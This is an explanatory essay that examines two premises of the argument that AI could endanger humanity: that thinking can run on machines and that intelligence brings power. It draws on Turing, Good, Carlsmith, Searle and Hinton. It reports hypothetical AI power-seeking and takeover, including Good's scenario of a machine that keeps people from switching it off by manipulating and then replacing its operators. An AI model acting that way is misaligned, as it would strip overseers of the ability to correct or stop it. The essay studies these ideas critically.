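# Can thinking run on a machine, and does intelligence bring power? The two premises behind the case for AI danger

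## The two premises and the argument they support

The argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity starts from two claims. The first is that thinking does not need a brain, so a machine could do it. The second is that intelligence did more than any other ability to give humans control of their surroundings. Many people find both claims close to obvious, but many others, including some biologists and social scientists, think at least one is wrong or badly put. Even if both are true, it takes further argument to conclude that a software system threatens anybody.

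### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, with each step marked, the argument runs:

1. Cognition can run on a machine. (First premise.)
2. Intelligence is what gave humans control of their surroundings. (Second premise.)
3. Machines can come to exceed humans in intelligence. (Addition.)
4. So a software system could gain control comparable to what humans have now. (Inference from 1, 2 and 3.)
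5. If the aims of such a system conflict with human aims, people are in danger. (Addition.)

A machine can think, and thinking made humans powerful. Both premises could be true even if the best possible machine thought only about as well as a below-average person, so the argument also needs step 3, which says that machines *can* come to exceed people. The usual support for step 3 is that the human brain is physically limited. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a long analysis of the danger argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, lists the limits: the brain has roughly a hundred billion neurons, each firing at most a few hundred times a second, and it runs on about 20 watts and has to fit in a skull. A computer can fill a warehouse, and its chips tick some ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. That ratio doesn't measure how fast a machine would think,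 because one tick of a chip does not do the work of one neuron. Nothing in physics is known to stop cognitive ability at the human level, which is nearly enough to support step 3, since that step claims only that exceeding people is possible.

That "can" carries over to step 4, because two claims about what is possible and one about what happened support only a conclusion about what is possible. The historical claim also concerns a single species, which had hands, language and long childhoods as well as large brains. Applying it to software requires assuming that intelligence gave that species its power and would do the same alongside different traits.

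People often make that leap by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans now control the fate of chimpanzees, the argument goes, because we are more intelligent, since chimpanzees are hardly weaker than we are. So we should be wary of building something that surpasses us as we surpass them. Carlsmith shares the wariness but calls the comparison "far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate, so even a big advantage in intelligence does not always bring control. He adds that chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will have a good deal of say in how they build AI.

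Step 5 is a conditional, and its "if" is a large one. The aims have to conflict in fact, the system needs some way to act on the world, and nobody must be able to stop it. None of this follows from steps 1 to 4. Carlsmith's own argument gives an idea of how much has to go in. It has six premises:

- By 2070 it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy and persuasion.
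- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but look attractive to deploy anyway.
- Some of the deployed systems do seek power, with very costly results.
- The problem grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost control.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

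Carlsmith accepts the general picture of intelligence as a powerful force, but after working through the six premises he put the chance of such a catastrophe at only about 5% in 2021, and raised it to above 10% in 2022. He describes the original figure as subjective and highly unstable. The estimates are low partly because of the 2070 deadline, but mostly because the general picture implies only that such a catastrophe could happen, not that it will.

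### What the words mean

Much of the disagreement about the two premises comes from words used in more than one sense, so defining a few of them helps.

*Cognition* is the set of processes by which a system takes in information, learns, reasons, plans and selects actions, whether or not it feels anything. A driver who sees that a bridge is shut, works out another route and turns round has done most of this. The *substrate* of a process is the physical material and machinery in which it runs. The same song can be stored in different substrates, such as the vinyl of a record or the silicon of a phone's memory. The substrate of human cognition is neurons and the tissue around them.

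*Substrate independence* is the claim that a process depends on how its parts are organised and not on what they are made of. Chess players who have lost a bishop can use a bottle cap instead, because the game is defined by its rules and the positions of the pieces. In *Substrate-Independence* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark notes that to work out how sound fades with distance or bends through a doorway, we need only one number about the air, the speed of the wave, and can ignore the oxygen and nitrogen. Physicists used the wave equation long before they had established that atoms exist.

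*Substrate flexibility* is the weaker claim that a process can occur in more than one kind of material, though perhaps not in every kind. People can build bridges from stone, timber or steel, for example, but not from wet sand. Tegmark's considered view is closer to this claim than the slogan that ends his essay, that matter doesn't matter. He writes that the choice of material is free, provided that the material can form simple parts, such as neurons or logic gates, which in combination can carry out any computation. Most matter, left as it is, doesn't meet that condition. The weaker claim is enough for step 1, provided that computer chips are among the materials that work.

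*Intelligence* is the most troublesome of these terms because it has a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense it is the whole set of mental abilities that separates humans from mice, including social skill and practical judgement. Someone who runs a restaurant uses it to guess how much fish to order and to notice that the cook is about to quit. In the narrow sense it is skill at abstract reasoning and technical problems, such as a hard sudoku, and is roughly what tests and benchmarks measure. The second premise is far more plausible in the broad sense. Carlsmith uses that sense when he describes a loose cluster of abilities to plan, learn, communicate, imagine and cooperate, which people use within a culture and technology they inherit.

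A common mistake is to argue for step 2 with the broad sense of "intelligence" and for step 3 with the narrow one. Humans may owe their position to social skill, judgement and reasoning together, so even if machines soon surpassed everyone at technical problems, they would not necessarily have what gave humans that position. Some writers make the opposite mistake and define intelligence by what it achieves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of the danger argument, come close to this when they describe intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. Such a definition makes step 2 true almost automatically, but step 3 then requires showing that machines can have intelligence in this demanding sense. Carlsmith avoids this by saying explicitly that he does not use the word to mean "achieving objectives".

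*Power* is the ability to bring about what one wants in the world, including against resistance. A landlord who can raise the rent over a tenant's protests has power, even if the tenant is much better at arithmetic.

### Why consciousness is a different question

None of the five steps involves consciousness, in the sense of there being something it feels like to be a system. A program can beat a chess grandmaster or plan a cyberattack whether or not it feels anything. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He granted that there is some mystery about consciousness but doubted that anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

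In 1970, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a world in which machines have taken over, humans have died out, and the society of machines carries on in complex and interesting ways with nobody there to be interested in it. He called this a "zombie world". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes the passage. Whether to call such a world pointless depends on whether the machines are conscious, but humans would be extinct either way.

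The two questions get mixed up partly because philosophers have used the term "substrate independence" for both. *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses it to mean that a system that implements the right computational structures can have conscious experiences, whether in silicon or in a brain. Bostrom needed that version because he was asking whether we might ourselves be simulated people. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that experience like ours could exist in a variety of non-biological forms. If he is right, that would count against Bostrom's simulated people but not against software that plans better than a general. Tegmark thinks that consciousness is substrate-independent too, but he presents this as an additional idea beyond the claim about intelligence, and says that nobody yet knows which principles information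 processing must obey to be conscious.

Whether an AI system is conscious matters a great deal to what people might owe it. Consciousness would affect the danger argument only if some useful mental ability required feeling, and a critic has to defend that claim about capability separately.

### From Babbage's engine to Harris's three assumptions

The fear that machines will succeed humans is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler warned, in the first piece listed in lukeprog's timeline, that people were giving machines a self-regulating power that would be to them what intellect had been to the human race. He proposed destroying every machine. Butler already held something like the second premise, since he thought intellect had made humans dominant, but he didn't explain how a machine might think.

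In 1950, some people thought it important that computers and nervous systems are both electrical. Turing called this a superstition and pointed to the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer that the Cambridge mathematician Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century but never completed. It was to work entirely by wheels and cards. Since Babbage's machine was not electrical and all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, Turing argued that the use of electricity "cannot be of theoretical importance" and is merely a fast way of sending signals.

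The argument here depends on the word "equivalent". Turing had in mind machines that move in clicks from one definite state to another, like a wheel with three positions. A table that lists the next state for each state and input describes such a machine completely. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can use the table to work out what the machine will do, so it can mimic any machine of this type, which is why Turing called computers universal. The argument shows convincingly that material makes no difference *among computers*. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of brains, and Turing conceded that the nervous system is certainly not a machine of this type. He thought that a questioner in his test could not take advantage of the difference.

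A year later Turing went much further. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme, he thought it probable that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" once they had begun to think. He then said, in words that lukeprog quotes, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". The passage covers the whole path from step 1 to step 4, but Turing used "expect" where the premises support only "could". He did not say there what the machines would want.

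In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave a reason for thinking that machines would not stop at the human level. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The argument for an explosion bears on step 3, but it assumes that each improvement makes the next one possible with a reasonable amount of effort, which the definition does not guarantee.

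Good saw both promise and danger in such a machine. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. In 1959 he had written that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. By 1970 he was also worried about opposition, since a machine might make sure that nobody switched it off, first by recommending its own well-paid operators and later by replacing them with robots. Good, a founder of the present debate, was therefore treating aims and opposition as problems in their own right fifty years before it.

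Bostrom gave the best-known modern statement of the second premise, that intelligence brings power, in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that far exceed humans at nearly all mental tasks. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary, our species owes its dominant position to capabilities that other animals' brains lack. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and ours might come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. The description from the publisher, Oxford University Press, includes a step that the shorter summary omits, which is that human brains developed the technologies and complex social organisation that make us powerful. Anyone who attributes our power mostly to social organisation will object to the argument at this step. The same description says that humanity's fate would then depend on the superintelligence's goals, so here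 too its goals are a separate matter from its power.

In June 2016 the argument reached an audience of millions through a talk by the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* Anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible, or even inevitable, must according to Harris find fault with one of three assumptions:

- Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
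- People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
- Humans do not stand at the peak of intelligence or anywhere near it.

The assumption about information processing is the first premise. Harris supports it by pointing out that the brain is made of atoms and thinks flexibly across many domains. The other two assumptions belong to step 3. The second premise is not one of the three assumptions, but Harris relies on it when he calls intelligence our most valuable resource and gives that as the reason people will keep improving machines. If all three assumptions hold, they lead to a superintelligence. Harris explains the danger in a separate remark, saying that machines so much more competent than we are could destroy us through the slightest divergence between their goals and ours. He compares this with the way builders treat ants that are in the way of a building, and adds that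 it applies to machines "whether they're conscious or not".

Because the argument has several steps, its defenders and critics often address different ones and fail to answer each other. In the 2016 Idle Words talk *Superintelligence*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski says most people will find it easy to accept that the mind arises from ordinary physics and that electronics could in principle emulate a brain. He disputes the steps that follow. He remarks that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, despite being far more intelligent than the cat, and that the smartest person Cegłowski ever met spent his days playing video games. Arguing that brains are made of atoms doesn't answer him, because he has already granted that point. Likewise, listing what machines can do doesn't answer Godfrey-Smith's doubts about machine experience.

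## The case that thinking does not need a brain

Cegłowski readily grants that electronics could in principle do what a brain does. One way to argue for this is to start with something far simpler than a brain, adding two digits, and then see how much carries over to thought.

### One sum in three materials

The simplest arithmetic in a computer is adding two binary digits, each 0 or 1. The answer is zero, one or two, which is 00, 01 or 10 in binary. A device that does this addition, called a half adder, therefore has two inputs and two outputs, a carry digit on the left and a sum digit on the right.

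| First input | Second input | Carry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Anything that turns inputs into outputs in this way is a half adder. An engineer can build one from relays, the electrical switches of old telephone exchanges, in which current through a coil pulls a metal contact from one position to another. Two relays in a row give the carry, because current gets through only when both are closed. Two relays wired like the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase, where flipping either one turns the light on or off, give the sum.

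A transistor is a switch without moving parts, in which a voltage on one terminal controls the current between two others. Four transistors make a NAND gate, whose output is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Five NAND gates are enough for a half adder, four for the sum and one more for the carry.

Neurons can do it too, at least in a simplified model. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described model cells that either fire or stay silent. A cell fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses, the contacts through which other cells excite it, are active at nearly the same moment. One active inhibitory synapse stops it completely. McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Pitts, a logician, built their networks from four small circuits, and a half adder can use each of them once. Suppose every cell needs two active synapses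 to fire:

- An AND cell receives one synapse from each input, so it fires only if both inputs fire.
- An OR cell receives two synapses from each input, so either input is enough.
- The sum cell receives two synapses from the OR cell and an inhibitory one from the AND cell. It fires if one input fired but not both.
- The carry cell receives two synapses from the AND cell. It merely repeats that cell's signal one step later, so that the carry and the sum come out together.

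All three devices match the table, but they differ in almost everything else. A relay takes several milliseconds to move its contact. McCulloch and Pitts gave the delay at a synapse as more than half a millisecond, so the two steps of the neural adder take over a millisecond. The transistors in a modern chip finish in well under a billionth of a second. A relay's coil draws current for as long as it holds the contact, whereas a transistor gate uses most of its energy when it switches. A real neuron uses sugar and oxygen just to stay ready to fire.

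The devices also fail in different ways, since relay contacts collect dust and synapses sometimes don't pass a signal on. In *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, his plan for an early computer, the mathematician John von Neumann (1945) warned that every device has some chance of malfunctioning and that a single error can spoil the whole output. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a calculation of a million steps will contain at least one error about 63% of the time. So the table stays the same across materials only if the parts are reliable enough.

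Von Neumann nevertheless put toothed wheels, telegraph relays, vacuum tubes and the neurons of higher animals in one class. Each has distinct states and can trigger others of its kind. Each also draws its energy from a source other than the incoming signal, so one element can trigger several more. Most matter does none of this, so the example supports only substrate flexibility, the idea that some different materials can do the same job.

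A NAND gate must output 1 when both inputs are 0, but in a loop-free net of model neurons, nothing fires unless some input does. McCulloch and Pitts proved that such nets can compute every logical function except those that output 1 when all inputs are 0. Adding one cell that fires all the time removes this limit, much as a power supply does for transistors. Since NAND gates can be combined to compute any logical function, relays, transistors and model neurons can all do the same logic.

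This does not show that real neurons work this way. McCulloch and Pitts knew that a neuron's threshold shifts with its electrical and chemical condition and that learning changes the network permanently. They argued that for any such network there is an imaginary one, with fixed connections, that behaves equivalently, but they added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". Their equivalence also ignores exact timing, which hardly matters in arithmetic but does matter in catching a ball, where working out the landing spot two seconds too late is no use.

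### One machine that runs every program

Universality connects a half adder, which does one job, to a brain, which does a great many. It means that one general-purpose computer can run any program that another can. Turing relied on this result, which he had proved in 1936, when he argued in 1950 that electricity is of no theoretical importance. Agüera y Arcas (2025), an AI researcher who defends a functional view of intelligence, explains how the proof works.

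Turing imagined a machine that reads, writes and erases symbols on an endless tape, following a finite list of rules. Different jobs need different lists, but any list can itself be written as symbols on a tape. Turing described a universal machine that reads the rules of any other machine and simulates it one step at a time. At each step, it checks which state the other machine would be in and which symbol it would be reading, finds the rule for that case, carries it out and notes the new state. It produces the same output as the other machine. A phone does much the same when it runs an arcade game from the 1980s. The phone has none of the old cabinet's circuits, but a program calculates what they would have done.

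Many different machines are universal in this sense, so each can run the others' programs, given enough memory and time. Agüera y Arcas lists pencil and paper, cogs, silicon chips, a billiard table and a test tube as ways to build one. The proof doesn't limit how much memory or time a program may need. A person with a pencil could run a modern chess program in principle, but probably wouldn't live long enough to work out the first move.

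A universal computer also has limits. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Extending universality from computers to brains therefore requires the assumption that a computer can calculate the processes that produce thought, at least closely enough to reproduce the behaviour.

Agüera y Arcas believes that life is entirely computational. He points out that DNA works like a tape of instructions and that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, build what the instructions specify. The comparison is good, but bodies also do things that no calculation can replace. A kidney has to remove urea from the blood, and even a perfect calculation of that process would leave the urea there. By contrast, a machine such as the half adder that calculates the right answer to a sum has actually done the sum. Thinking looks more like this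 than like the kidney's work, because it mostly produces answers, decisions and signals to muscles.

### Functionalism and the hungry octopus

Functionalism extends that last thought to mental states in general. It holds that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example, in which pain is the state that injuries usually cause and that makes a creature wince, worry, think its body is damaged and want the feeling to end. On this account, a silicon Martian with a state that did all of this would be in pain.

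The half adder is too simple to illustrate this fully, because its output depends only on its present inputs. A turnstile is a little closer to a mind. When it is locked, a push does nothing and a coin unlocks it; when it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. We can completely describe the locked state by what follows from a coin or a push, whether the bolt is steel or a magnet. These rules can be written as a table, and early functionalists thought of minds as enormously more complicated tables. Believing that it will rain makes people take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry, so a mind's table has to relate inner states to one another as well as to behaviour.

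In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) proposed functionalism as a hypothesis about what pain is rather than what the word means. He described creatures using tables that list, for each state and each set of sensory inputs, the probability of every next state and every movement. He admitted that everything has some such table, so having one doesn't show that something can feel pain. On his hypothesis, a creature that can feel pain needs a table that gives it something like preferences and an ability to learn from experience, and it needs sensors that normally signal damage.

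Putnam's rival was the theory that each type of mental state is one physical and chemical state of the brain. His argument against it is the classic argument from multiple realizability:

1. If the rival theory is right, every animal that can be hungry has the same physical brain state when it is hungry.
2. Mammals and octopuses both get hungry.
3. Their brains, which evolved along separate lines, very probably don't share such a state.
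4. So hunger is very probably not a physical brain state, and the rival theory fails.

Putnam himself supplied the best evidence on the other side. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, yet have almost the same structure, and brains might have converged in the same way. He thought this possible but ambitious to assume, especially since the rival theory has to hold for every mental state. He also argued that when two animals behave alike, we have good reason to suspect that they are organised alike, but much weaker reason to suspect that they match in physical detail. Philosophers still dispute how often multiple realization occurs.

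Even if Putnam is right about hunger, the octopus shows only that different *brains* can share a mental state, since it too has a living nervous system made of neurons. Applying the result to computers requires functionalism itself, the assumption that only a mental state's role matters. Many people reject that assumption for pain. It is much easier to accept for planning, since a system that compares several routes to a goal and takes the one most likely to work has made a plan, whatever it runs on.

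Functionalism assumes very little about physics. Putnam noted that even a body with a soul could fit one of his tables. For the same reason, the theory cannot show by itself that ordinary physical parts can fill the roles, let alone do so fast enough to be useful. Putnam later came to doubt the machine version of his theory, partly because two creatures might share a belief while running different programs. If so, even more kinds of system could have that belief.

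### Replacing neurons one at a time

A well-known thought experiment turns a brain into a machine one neuron at a time. A surgeon replaces a neuron with a tiny device that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron would. The neighbouring cells receive the same signals as before, so they behave as before, and the patient notices no change in her behaviour. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until none are left. If no single replacement changed what the patient does, the whole series didn't either, and something without any neurons now talks, plans and shops just as she did.

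Cochlear implants do the inner ear's job of turning sound into stimulation of the auditory nerve. Agüera y Arcas uses them to argue that a replacement part works exactly to the extent that it does what the original did. But the inner ear is a sensor with a known job, so it is much easier to replace than the parts of the brain that plan.

The conclusion follows almost automatically for behaviour, because the devices by definition do for their neighbours whatever the neurons did. But such a device may not be physically possible. Real neurons release and absorb chemicals, respond to hormones, grow new connections, and change as they learn. A device that copied only the electrical pulses would soon behave differently from the cell it replaced. If the device has to handle chemicals as well, the first replacements may need to contain fluids, as cells do.

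This requirement shrinks as the surgeon continues. Two neighbouring devices can exchange any signal that does the same job, so only devices that border living tissue have to handle real chemicals. By the end, the only border left is at the nerves and blood vessels that connect the brain to the rest of the body.

Small errors could still add up across a hundred billion devices. Brains tolerate a good deal of noise and keep working after some of their cells die, so an exact copy is probably unnecessary, but we can't infer from this how much error a fully artificial brain could tolerate. Philosophers mostly use the story to ask whether the patient's experience would fade during the replacement, but for the danger argument it is enough if her ability to plan survives.

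### Chalmers's emulation argument

Instead of swapping the brain's parts, one could copy their workings in software. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, states this argument with its premises separated, so that opponents can see which one they have to deny:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate that machine before long.
3. An emulation of it would be AI.
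4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

The wording is more cautious than it looks. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. Things that could prevent such AI include a disaster such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, and a deliberate decision to stop. An emulation has to simulate the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how people behave, but it doesn't have to predict what a particular person will say on a given day.

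Chalmers supports the claim that the brain is a machine by comparing it to the body's other organs. Each appears to be a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, and the brain seems to be no exception. He argues that emulating the brain should be possible because we can simulate physical processes as closely as we like, and because science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. An emulation would be AI almost by definition, since it would behave much as people do.

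The claim about emulation relies most on physics and is also the easiest to doubt in practice. A simulation can be possible in principle and still need more computing power than anyone will ever build, depending on how much detail it must include. If capturing what each neuron does is enough, the task is enormous but of a familiar kind. Simulating every molecule would be vastly harder. Chalmers's argument doesn't show which level of detail is needed.

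Some critics deny that a computer could match human thinking. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers thinks these objections fail, but adds that even if Penrose is right, people could build artificial systems that use the same quantum processes, since Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system. This reply works as a defence of artificial intelligence, but it weakens the danger argument considerably, because a machine built around those quantum processes would not be software that runs on ordinary computers.

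John Searle holds that even a complete emulation might lack a mind. Chalmers responds by stipulating that intelligence means behaviour and the disposition to behave. A system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The remaining objection is that something non-physical affects what the brain does and that nobody could copy it. Chalmers sympathises with some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that it steers behaviour in ways no machine could reproduce. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

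Emulation is also a poor way to build anything smarter than people. Chalmers points out that past a certain point, better emulation makes a system more faithful to the brain but no more intelligent. The emulation argument therefore supports the first premise of the case for AI danger, but it doesn't show that machines can exceed humans.

His second argument doesn't involve copying a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed an immensely long history or extraordinary luck. Evolution also worked with living cells, so its success shows that blind processes can produce intelligence, but not that intelligence can be produced in silicon, which the emulation argument addresses directly.

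### Digital and mortal computation

Even if thinking can occur in a material other than brain tissue, the choice of material may still matter a great deal. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton contrasts two ways of building a machine that learns.

In a digital computer, software is separate from hardware. A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots, consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects others. The same weights give the same network on any suitable machine. This requires manufacturers to make the chips very precisely and the circuits to keep every signal clearly at 0 or 1. Both take energy. In return, the network can run on new machines after the old ones are gone, which is why Hinton calls it "immortal".

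The alternative is to let each piece of hardware be different. Analog circuits, which use the whole range of values between 0 and 1, can run on very little power, and a learning procedure could exploit one device's quirks without anyone measuring them. But the resulting weights would be useless in a device with different quirks. When the hardware fails, everything it has learned is lost, so Hinton calls this "mortal" computation. The only way to pass the knowledge on is to train a new device to imitate the old one's outputs, which he compares to education and describes as slow and painful.

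Brains are mortal in this sense, and some researchers think machines might have to be as well. *Mortal Computation* (2023) defines the idea more strictly, as computation that cannot be separated from the material that carries it out, and argues that general AI may need it, perhaps alongside ordinary computation. The paper also stresses the advantages of mortal computation in a world worried about climate change. Hinton, by contrast, thinks digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge. His reason is that digital machines can learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly, and he knows of nothing for analog hardware that works nearly as well at large scale.

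If an analog chip that used mortal computation could think, it would prove that thinking doesn't need a brain, but nobody could copy its mind onto a thousand other chips overnight. The familiar picture of AI that can spread across the world's computers depends on a stronger claim, that thinking is possible in portable software.

### What software could do that brains cannot

If thinking does run in portable software, several advantages over human brains are supposed to follow. The website AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, gives a typical list, and Hinton adds pooled learning:

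- Copying: developers need a huge amount of computing power to train a model, and can then use it to run a great many copies. It takes about twenty years to raise one more engineer, but a company can start another copy of a program as soon as it has a free machine.
- Speed: a computer could do the same computation as a brain in a millionth of the time, provided that it had a million times the computing power per second.
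- Size: a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a data centre doesn't.
- Editing: programmers can change software directly, although nobody fully understands what the weights of a large network do, so many edits are a matter of trial and error.
- Pooled learning: copies of a network can study different data and then combine what they have learned.

Pooled learning depends on the copies being identical. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies, which then train on different books. Training would raise the weight by 0.04 in one copy and by 0.02 in the other. Both can apply the average increase, 0.03, so that each has a weight of 0.53 that reflects both books. Two people can't do this because no connection in one brain corresponds exactly to a connection in the other, so they have to talk. According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton said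 in a June 2025 lecture that this makes digital systems millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. Pooling gives each copy more experience but doesn't help it learn more from each piece of that experience, and children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a chatbot needs.

AISafety.info also responds to the objection that success depends on determination or courage as much as on intelligence, arguing that whatever process improves the intelligence of AI systems can improve those traits too. This may be true of persistence at a task, which developers can measure and reward, but it is less obvious for traits that nobody knows how to test.

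The usual ratio of ten million between chips and neurons compares a processor's clock, which ticks about 2 billion times a second (2 GHz), with neurons, which fire up to about 200 times a second (200 Hz). It is a poor measure of thinking speed, partly because neurons work in parallel. A hundred billion neurons firing 200 times a second would produce 20 trillion firings a second, ten thousand times a single processor's tick rate. Most neurons fire much less often, but each firing affects thousands of other cells, and a chip would need many operations to imitate that.

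The time a thought takes depends as much on the number of steps as on the speed of each one. A person can recognise a face in about half a second. At 200 Hz, that leaves time for at most a hundred firings in a row, and the brain manages it by doing an enormous amount at each step. A language model with a hundred billion weights typically needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one word or part of a word. A 2 GHz processor doing one operation per tick would take 100 seconds. Real systems are much quicker because their chips do thousands of operations in each tick and many chips share the work.

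Clock rates have barely risen since the mid-2000s, while computers have gone from struggling to recognise a cat in a photograph to writing working programs. A more useful comparison is how long a person and a machine each take to do the same work equally well. The answer varies enormously between kinds of work.

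## The case that thinking depends on living, embodied matter

The examples of the half adder, the emulated brain and the patient with artificial neurons all rely on the idea that thinking is a job, and that anything that does the job is thinking. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued against this idea with a story about someone who does the job perfectly without understanding anything.

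### Searle's Chinese room

Searle imagines that he is alone in a locked room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside push in slips of paper with Chinese questions on them. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, which tells him which shapes to push back. The rules are so good that his replies read like a native speaker's, and the people outside believe that someone in there knows Chinese. He argues from this as follows:

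1. A computer running a program does only what he does in the room, which is to handle symbols according to their shapes.
2. He doesn't come to understand Chinese by doing this.
3. So no computer understands anything just because it is running a program.

Searle regarded the brain as a machine, and his argument didn't depend on souls. He allowed that materials other than neurons might produce understanding if they had the same causal powers as brain tissue. But he thought a program couldn't supply those powers, just as a simulated rainstorm can't make anyone wet.

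An essay in The New Atlantis gives a more ordinary case. A friend hands you a long list of instructions, each about as simple as deciding whether two numbers are equal. By following them correctly, you put a shelf of books in alphabetical order, but you may never find out that the numbers stood for books. The essay concludes that symbols mean something only under a code that people have chosen, so a computer on its own no more does arithmetic than a falling ball does physics. That would count against the claim that a half adder has really done a sum. The argument is much weaker once a computer controls something. If a chip works a car's brakes, whether the car stops doesn't depend on how anyone reads the symbols.

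The usual answer to Searle is the systems reply. Its defenders argue that the man in the room is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook, the slips and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The man doesn't have to understand it, just as no single neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English. Searle responded that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that his head would then contain two systems. Asked in Chinese about its favourite food, the memorised system might answer "dumplings", while Searle, asked in English, would say "steak" and have no idea what he had just written in Chinese.

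Neither side has a decisive argument, but the story is misleading about scale. A man who did one arithmetic operation a second would need more than six thousand years to produce a single word the way a language model with a hundred billion weights does. Searle could reply that speed adds nothing to understanding. Still, our sense that nothing in the room understands comes from picturing a clerk with a book, who would be far too slow to hold the conversation.

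Even if Searle is right, that doesn't refute the case for AI danger, because his thought experiment assumes that the room gives good answers. Someone who asked it in Chinese how to break into a bank's network would get a workable plan.

### Skill, bodies and staying alive

Searle assumes the rulebook can be written, but another philosopher, Hubert Dreyfus, doubted that. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how a learner becomes an expert. A new driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced one changes when the engine sounds strained and usually couldn't state a rule for it. Writing the rule down doesn't help much, because it has exceptions, such as a steep hill, and the exceptions have exceptions. According to Dreyfus, people don't need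 an endless list of rules because having bodies and needs and growing up among other people has given them a feel for what a situation calls for.

Dreyfus was writing about programs made of explicit rules, and he was largely right about those. Programmers never managed to write rules that let a machine see or talk as well as a child. But in 1965 he also reported that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him at the game.

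Machine learning avoids the difficulty he described, because nobody has to write the rules. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs are good, and its developers can't state what it has learned any more than the driver can. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the Dreyfus brothers thought such networks more promising, but said a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a human-like body. That may be true, but a network that generalises in its own way could still be very good at finding flaws in software. A robot also has a body without being alive, so an argument from embodiment alone doesn't show that thinking requires life.

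Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that thinking requires life. They say that an algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has already settled what the problem is and what counts as a solution, while organisms live in a large world, where any of countless features might matter. Which features matter depends on the organism. At the size of a paramecium, a single-celled creature, water behaves like syrup, and the paramecium has to drill its way through. A porpoise hardly notices the stickiness and needs a streamlined shape.

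Jaeger and colleagues call the ability to pick out what matters "relevance realization", and they argue that it can't be an algorithm:

- Nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter, and the ones that do matter have no property in common that a program could search for.
- Rules of thumb narrow the search, but choosing the right one requires having already recognised what sort of situation this is.
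- A further procedure for recognising situations would need limits on its own search, and a procedure to set those limits, and so on for ever.
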